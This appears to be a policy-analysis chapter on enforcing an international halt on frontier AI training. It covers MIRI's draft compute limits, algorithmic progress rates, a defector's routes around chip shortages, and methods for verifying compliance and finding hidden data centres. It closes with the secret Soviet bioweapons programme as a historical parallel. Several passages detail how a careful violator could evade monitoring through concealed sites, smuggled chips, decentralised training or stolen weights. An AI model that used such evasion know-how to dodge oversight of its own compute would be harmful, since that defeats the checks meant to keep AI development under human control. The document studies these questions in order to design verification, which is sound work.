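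A middle power with imported chips, perhaps a rich Gulf state, could not replace them once the exporters stopped selling, but it might already have enough. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in less than ten months. The country would probably find it harder to recruit a team that could use the chips well.

A small private group might have 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty compares this hardware to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. With today's methods, the group could not train a frontier model from scratch, but it could modify one that somebody else had published.

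### A coalition that controls the chips

MIRI accepts that a single careless project outside the agreement could make everyone else's restraint worthless, if it got as far as superintelligence. But it argues that a project without chips would not get that far, so a halt can work before every country has joined. The coalition would have to include the United States, China and the countries that control the chip supply. Within it, the draft treaty sets these limits:

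| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must move it to a registered, monitored site |

The limits are low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid companies from repeating work they have already done.

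Countries outside the coalition could not buy advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and the chips they already had would gradually break down or become obsolete. They could not secretly rent the coalition's chips either, since inspectors would check how members used them. Members' citizens could not legally fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. A country that joined would get access to the coalition's data centres for approved uses, while one that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions and eventually sabotage. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help dismantle its own capacity during that time.

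This is a good answer to the complaint that a halt needs nearly 200 countries to comply. But it does not help if China or the United States is the hold-out, and MIRI admits that countries with very large numbers of chips have to join as well. The argument also makes Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea more important than one would expect from their own AI companies. If one of them refused to join, it might never train a frontier model, but it could sell another hold-out what is needed to train one.

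Countries outside the coalition would still cause problems for a halt, even if they had few chips. MIRI expects their companies could undercut those inside the coalition, which would give firms a reason to lobby their governments against joining. Members could hide forbidden research in countries without inspectors. Outsiders could also keep improving chips and algorithms until much smaller clusters became dangerous. MIRI thinks a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way. Whether that estimate is right depends mainly on how fast compute requirements fall.

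### How fast compute requirements fall

A standard estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covering 2012 to 2023, is that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. More recent estimates are higher, partly because they include post-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of a factor of ten a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between two and 50. He adds that his guess could easily change from day to day.

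MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This rate is more relevant to a defector that is behind, which can move faster by learning from the leader's models. Data from 2023 to 2025 show the required compute falling by a factor of 16 or 60 per year, depending on the method. The overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from two to 200. As a check, the paper compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. Critics replied that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and that the method is unreliable because its results for individual capability levels range from a factor of two per year to about 30,000.

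A controlled experiment produced a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and left out post-training, so it probably misses much of what frontier developers have gained. The results also suggest that a defector could make a lot of progress just by filtering its data better.

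The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that with today's methods a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit, and that a defector is willing to train for six months. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. If C is the compute needed today, c is what the cluster can do in six months and f is the factor by which the requirement falls each year, the defector has to wait

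t = ln(C/c) / ln(f)

years before it can start a sufficient run.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | f = 2 | f = 3 | f = 10 | f = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.3 years | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,000 | 7.3 years | 4.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 | 4.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |

The rate matters more than the exact size of the cluster. Raising the rate from a factor of three to a factor of ten saves the owner of 1,000 chips about as much time as buying 9,000 more chips.

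Falling requirements would also force the coalition to keep lowering its limits. If requirements fell by a factor of three each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so within about four years inspectors would have to worry about home computers too. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so their draft restricts research as well as training. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer design alone cut compute requirements by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of progress at the historical rate.

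### Whether a lone defector would progress as fast

The table assumes that the defector benefits from progress at the usual rate. But that rate comes from a whole industry with rapidly growing compute, and if the halt covered research, most of the industry would stop contributing.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, a defector with a tenth of the industry's research labour and a hundredth of its research compute would progress at about 3.5% of the industry's speed. The 1.2 years in the table, for a cluster of 10,000 and a factor of ten, would become 34 years. This is another illustration, and it understates the defector's progress in one respect, because a defector that starts out behind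 can copy much of what others published before the halt.

AI could supply some of the missing labour. If it multiplied the defector's research labour by ten, the 34 years would shrink to nine and a half. METR attributes about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli argues that this leaves out the extra research compute a company would buy for its more productive researchers. Once he includes it, AI's direct share falls below half. A defector with a fixed stock of chips could not buy that extra compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that a shortage of chips would slow the defector. He thinks Anthropic has roughly doubled its speed through additional labour without running short of compute, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He expects compute might still become a constraint later.

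Small training runs may further handicap a defector, because some algorithms help much more in large runs. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect would probably do little to slow a leading company whose compute stopped growing. But a defector with a hundredth of the leader's compute may never train a model large enough to benefit from the leader's best ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress as directly dependent on compute. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. Taken literally, the model implies that a defector that could never add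 to its chips would eventually stop improving.

Recent progress has been uneven, however. OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict unseen text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). This could be because AI has made research faster. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all its accumulated research at once. If so, the jump is weak evidence of the long-run rate. But it would also mean that a developer can appear to make no progress for two years and then catch up in a few months, which is worrying for anyone who has to judge how far away a hold-out is.

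### Ways around a shortage of chips

A defector could spread its training over many sites. The draft treaty allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so somebody could buy 100 such clusters for about $50 million without registering any. Training involves a constant exchange of data and the connections between sites are slow, so the clusters would be less efficient than a single data centre with the same hardware. Even at a tenth of the data centre's efficiency, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, compared with 18 days at full efficiency. The draft therefore bans research on decentralised training, and inspectors would have to look for scattered sites as well as large ones.

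A defector that starts from existing weights can skip most of the work of pretraining. Distillation can also greatly reduce the compute it needs. In an early case that Ho cites, a small model kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute. Post-training can then make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. The draft's lower limit for post-training partly accounts for this, but a group with 16 H100s could reach even that limit in six months. Nobody can recall weights that are already public. A defector that stole the leader's best model would close the whole gap in a day and would then need chips only to go further.

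Any late agreement would have to deal with the chips that Nvidia and others have already sold. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total, so watching only new production would not be enough. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, and each year of delay leaves more chips to find. A stricter treaty could destroy existing chips and close the factories, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty keeps both so that people can go on using today's AI, and they acknowledge that this could leave the other parties little time to stop a defector.

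### Enough inputs before the halt ends

A lone defector can bring about the danger only if it has enough of these inputs to cross the dangerous level before the halt ends, so the length of the halt matters as much as the size of the defector. With a factor of ten in the table, the owner of 10,000 chips would finish its dangerous run after about 20 months, too late for a one-year halt but in time for a five-year one. The group with 16 chips would also finish within five years. If research elsewhere had really stopped, neither would be likely to reach the dangerous level in five years, unless the weights it started from were already close to it. China could probably reach it during any halt long enough to be worth having.

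## Checking that every participant has stopped

If China could reach a dangerous level of AI capability during a long halt, the United States will want proof that China has stopped, and China will want the same from the United States. Anthropic, which offered in June to pause if its rivals verifiably did too, expects this proof to be hard to get. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," it wrote, and the incentive to cheat quietly is enormous. Anthropic thinks that even noticing a violation, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies.

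Several studies reach more hopeful conclusions. They divide the work into two tasks: checking that nobody uses the AI chips participants have declared for forbidden training, and searching for undeclared chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focused more on declared chips than on hidden ones.

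### What declared chips are doing

The simplest method is a register in which each participant lists its chips and their locations. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start this at once, because it requires only permission to enter and no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors also check the design of each building, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, to make sure that no data centre contains a hidden room of undeclared chips.

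A chip could also prove its location from a distance. It would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show its maximum distance from each server. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the method fails if anyone extracts the key. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a use for this method that needs no treaty. The United States could let foreign buyers import chips only if they periodically proved that the chips were not in China (CNAS, 2025).

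Inspectors can't tell what a chip is being used for from its location, because the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe a system in which a data centre records every job its chips do. Inspectors check the records, then add up the hours that remain unexplained. The site passes if those hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors would need nearly complete records of how a site's chips were used. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 88 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out a single forbidden run. At a site with 1,000 H100s, 92% would be enough.

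To check the records, inspectors could pick some jobs at random, run them again and compare the results. If 2% of the recorded jobs were false and inspectors repeated 100, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one false entry. But the jobs contain commercial and perhaps military secrets, so they would have to be rerun in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could instead try to distinguish training from other work by outside signs such as power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would be reliable against a state trying to disguise the work.

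They are more optimistic about limiting the links between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of corrections at two bytes each comes to 200 gigabytes, and a run needs many sets. A thousand-word answer to a customer takes about six kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. The group could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run, and the inspectors would not need to see any code.

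This method would suit an agreement with a fairly high limit on training compute. A single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight months, so the draft treaty would need smaller groups or a second check. Progress in decentralised training would also weaken the method.

The most ambitious idea is to monitor each AI chip with a secure processor beside it. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip could connect to. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Engineers could add these processors to chips already in use.

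| Method | What it can show | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Register, visits and cameras | Where declared chips are | Permission to enter |
| Chips that prove their location | The same, from a distance | Better protection against tampering |
| Re-running recorded jobs | Whether the records are true | A data centre both sides trust |
| Limits on links | That separate groups cannot easily train together | Minor changes to existing technology, and access |
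| Secure processors | What each chip is doing | Design, testing and installation |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years. Those two years have passed. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the monitoring technology for Plan A was one to two years away. A month earlier, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* listed checks on chip use among the methods that still need significant research. For now, a halt would have to rely on people inspecting data centres in person. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology, though it makes inspections more intrusive.

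As a crude last resort, inspectors who cannot establish what the chips in a monitored building are doing can have the power cut and check that it stays off, since all the chips there share a power supply. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect control of declared chips to be technically achievable. Widespread power cuts would disrupt the AI services that most proposals promise to leave alone, because those services run on the same chips.

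### New chips and smuggled ones

Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work today because so few firms make advanced chips and the equipment for them. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build at present. If every new chip went straight onto the register, inspectors would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

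Experience with export controls is less encouraging. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of China's computing power for AI and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. The first starts with chips that left the legal market. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted or have gone missing. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.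 The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China, where reporters counted dozens, by their likely sales. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000.

Neither is precise. Most of the allegations have not been tested in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But many schemes probably go undetected. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and the press detect about a quarter of all diversion, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible and says the evidence is not enough to choose a figure confidently.

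Even the low end of the range would be enough for 29 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the smugglers evaded much weaker controls than a halt would have. Nobody tracked each chip from the factory, and it is legal inside China to sell the chips that America has banned. Under a halt, the Chinese government would have promised to help find such chips. But if that government broke the agreement itself, it could offer far more money and protection than any broker, and it would already have a large stock of chips that no American register had recorded.

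### Chips that nobody declared

A large data centre is easy to spot from above. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but give off about 10 megawatts of heat and need large water-cooled equipment. Ordinary buildings of that size rarely have such equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets.

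The threshold of 10,000 rests on this one piece of public research. Intelligence agencies may be able to see smaller sites. But chips are becoming more efficient, and 10 megawatts would run roughly 15,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2.

Electricity records also make large data centres easier to find than small ones. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number using more than 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to look into each one. The same study puts the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and a data centre near that lower threshold also resembles millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would need the local power company's help to use electricity records, whereas they could use satellites without anyone's permission.

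Paper records account for more chips than images do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, looking only at the largest sites, had located the buildings that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Investigators with legal powers could probably trace many of the rest, and might be left with around a million chips that nobody can place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to other suppliers as a further source of records, since data centres contain many specialised components besides chips.

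*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as likely to be the most effective of its 28 methods against secret projects. Both are ready to use. Intelligence agencies can follow payments, hiring and communications without waiting for a treaty. The paper suggests offering whistleblowers secure channels, asylum that extends to their families, and rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

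Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the treaty banning chemical weapons allows them to do at chemical plants. Under that treaty, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever done so, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse one another even when the rules permit it. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

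Whistleblowers may also be less likely to come forward in some countries than in others. An engineer in California who exposed a secret American project would risk prosecution and the loss of a career, but an engineer in China who exposed a Chinese one would probably risk more. Silence from Chinese laboratories would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance.

### How large a hidden project could be

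Most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents can be found if nobody tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state does try, nobody can fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They call deliberate concealment the least certain part of their analysis.

Plan A allows for a much larger total. Its supplement on secret projects, which a commenter quotes under *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that the effort could gather between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Colossus 2 has today.

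These estimates are closer than they look. Plan A's deal begins in 2029, when the world would have many more chips than now, and its figure covers everything a state could divert, perhaps to many sites. The figure also leaves out the chance that somebody discovers the project later. But it implies that waiting makes verification harder, because a search that misses 1% of all chips would miss about 200,000 today and could miss ten times as many in a few years.

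A project of this size would still be slow. The planners' best guess is that cutting research compute to a tenth makes rapid AI-driven progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If another tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 1% of a leader's compute would take three years to make the progress the leader makes in a month.

### Training runs and missile silos

Whether Anthropic's comparison is right depends on what a violator has to hide. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares missile silos with biotechnology, a contrast he takes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos stay in place and look like nothing else, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the treaty on biological weapons still has no inspectors. Daley places AI between the two. A large cluster is a physical installation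 that needs power, cooling and a fragile supply chain, but nobody can tell from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers.

So Anthropic is right about the training run but less clearly right about the building. Inspectors with access to the building could help with that. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centres seems possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for computations that protect each side's secrets. Scher and Thiergart think that, with substantial political will, countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do so very soon.

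Anthropic worries mainly about how long verification would take to develop, because the methods for checking nuclear treaties, and the trust behind them, took decades. It does not say that verification is impossible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* identifies the same problem. The hopeful studies do not really contradict this, because they describe what governments could do after a few years of serious work. By late 2026, Washington and Beijing had set up little more than a channel for reporting incidents. None of the studies shows how to find a small undeclared site, which is the case where the comparison with silos is most clearly correct.

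### Combining imperfect checks

Several imperfect methods can together catch most violations. Suppose satellite images, chip records and whistleblowers each have a 40% chance of exposing a violation, independently of one another. The chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 78%. A fourth independent method with the same 40% chance would raise this to about 87%.

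Real checks are not fully independent, because what defeats one often defeats the others. A small site gives off less heat, uses fewer chips and employs fewer people who might talk. A disciplined state is also likely to try to evade every check at once. Suppose half of all violators are careless and half are careful. Each check catches 70% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones, or 40% on average. Three such checks together catch 97% of the careless violators but only 27% of the careful ones, or 62% overall. A fourth adds only about five percentage points, and nearly all the violators who escape are careful ones, who are probably the most dangerous.

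Detection also becomes more likely the longer a project runs. A project with a 40% risk of discovery each year has a 22% chance of lasting three years undetected and an 8% chance of lasting five. The violator's real chances are again probably better than these figures, since a project that has survived two years is likely to be well hidden.

Adding checks also adds false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, together they flag 14%. Among 1,000 large data centres, that would be about 140 false alarms, perhaps alongside one real violation. Inspectors would have to visit every flagged site, or wait until two checks agreed and miss more violations.

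A halt may tolerate imperfect detection. In Gan's model, a chance of discovery of about one in three each year is enough to deter a breakout at the start. But this only helps if discovery comes before the advance is complete. Daley points out that an inspector who finds a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model is too late to give any warning.

### Inspection and espionage

States might refuse good inspections even when they want the agreement. Daley summarises an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. Each side needs to see enough to know that the other is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses in the other side that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. Suppose we rate access from 0 to 10. If one side needs at least 6 to feel reassured and the other considers anything above 4 too dangerous,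 they cannot make a deal.

The problem is worst in places like data centres, where satellites are not enough and forbidden and permitted work go on in the same building. Daley writes that inspectors checking a cluster could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military or intelligence work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

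New technology can make inspections less intrusive but their results more revealing. AI could combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data to work out when a laboratory plans to train its next model. It could do this years later with stored data. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to provide less data, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the fear grows. Opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand a standard that nobody could meet. He draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which found that how much doubt is acceptable depends on politicians as well as instruments. The failed bargaining over three or seven inspections a year was a dispute about how much doubt to accept.

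Most of the technical proposals are meant to give the inspector only a yes or no on compliance. Secure processors and cryptographic proofs could confirm that a job stayed within the rules without showing what it was. An AI reviewer could read a company's code and report only possible violations. Link limits reveal very little, because they restrict what the chips can do without anyone having to see the work. Daley proposes a general requirement he calls filterability. The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

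Nobody has shown that such checks would work against a hostile state. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it a conjecture that filtering would work for whole computing clusters. He proposes that both countries test the equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and an AI version would have to be much faster.

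Daley envisions a milder agreement than a halt, in which the United States and China would continue to train large models but would declare and monitor each run. A halt might need less intrusive inspection, because if all large training were forbidden, inspectors wouldn't have to understand what a particular run was for. But a halt would also give a cheater more to gain, so each side would want to be surer that the other was complying.

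### Research on a few chips

Research that needs very little compute is the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites Peter Barnett's study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The paper identifies no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. Even a halt that controlled every large data centre could therefore leave people free to discover how to train dangerous models with less compute.

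Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster. If inspectors monitor all the big clusters, they can review the code for each training run and ask about any method that was unknown when the halt began. A secret group could not then use its discoveries on those clusters, but it could still use them in a secret data centre, which is why the paper describes such sites as the most difficult problem.

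The law would also deter people. Few people have the skills to advance the frontier, and most of them would probably not risk prison. The paper's informal guess is that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. The paper calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the ban.

Known AI companies would be easier to watch. They could register their research plans in advance and let AI systems screen their code. Inspectors could work in their offices full time, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. These statements would cost very little, but they would not stop a company that was good at deception.

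Checking that everyone has stopped becomes harder as AI takes over the research. Replacing a human team with thousands of copies of a model removes the people who might report a violation. Inspectors could screen what people ask models to do, or allow monitored chips to run only approved models. But before approving a model, they would have to show that it could not do forbidden research, and nobody can yet do that reliably. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to screen nearly every cluster.

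Inspecting AI systems has the advantage that few people object to constant surveillance of a machine, but inspectors can watch only the machines they have found. A secret project now needs both chips and skilled people, and the authorities can look for either. Once models can do the research unaided, the authorities will have only the chips to look for.

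## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

During the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of people working on biological weapons while it belonged to a treaty that banned such weapons. The United States had already destroyed its own biological weapons, and it did not rebuild them even after it concluded that the Soviet Union was cheating. This is the clearest case of a halt that lasted despite a large secret violator.

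### The American renunciation and the treaty

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses.

American officials doubted that biological weapons were of much use. A cloud of germs goes where the wind takes it, and its victims may not fall ill for days, so a commander could not rely on it in battle. The United States could already use its nuclear weapons to deter or answer an attack. Biological weapons were also far cheaper than nuclear ones, and a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to gain from showing poorer countries that biological weapons worked.

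Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty on biological weapons that left out the harder subject of chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

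The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons completely but had no verification system, whereas the 1963 test ban had excluded the tests that negotiators could not agree how to verify.

### What the Soviet Union built

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, which dated from the 1920s. The expanded programme would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to treatment. For example, its planners wanted plague bacteria that common antibiotics could not kill. The Berg letter of 1974 asked biologists everywhere to put off experiments of that kind.

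The work took place in the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Estimates of the programme's size vary. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the staff at 65,000, including support workers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a peak of 25,000 to 32,000 people at 20 to 30 sites, probably because its count is narrower.

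At least seven or eight Soviet plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but its stocks still contained only strains that had not been genetically modified. It planned to deliver them by medium bomber, which could reach Europe and China but no part of the continental United States except Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for the common claim that the Soviet Union also had germ warheads for intercontinental missiles.

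Nixon's decision did not reassure Moscow. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how four Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, as the sites were becoming cancer research centres. Their leader complained that the tour had been superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to develop them too.

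The Americans had encouraged this belief. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the army continued an earlier deception campaign, using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was still running. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. After interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the false messages had not affected the Soviet decision. His book with Zilinskas is less definite. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the book calls the campaign "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing suspicion.

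Some of the pressure for the programme had little to do with the United States. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for modern biology and found generals easier to persuade than health officials. Former colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure Ovchinnikov said it.

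Zilinskas also thinks the military wanted to surprise its enemies with weapons they did not know about and could not defend against. Such a surprise is most valuable when everyone else has stopped, as is the private prize for undercutting the others in the weakest-link model. Soviet scientists could also learn from the American programme, which had ended. Nearly all their lines of research had precedents in American work from before 1969, and one of their small bombs closely resembled an American design that the Pentagon had declassified. A leader that halts can therefore still help a defector through work it has already published and work it publishes later because it no longer thinks the subject is sensitive.

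### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. That October a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany carried a vague report of a germ accident, and more detailed stories followed early in 1980. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

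In March 1980 the American Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that there was "a high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident had involved biological weapons stocks but did not think the evidence showed that the Soviet Union was still producing them.

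The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. He doubted the official American account, which relied heavily on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. He was also cautious because the United States was accusing Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigations he took part in failed to support that charge. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence favoured the Soviet explanation.

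Meselson changed his mind after he led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and returned the next year. The team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city, and that animals had died further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, so the spores must have escaped from the site into the air. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

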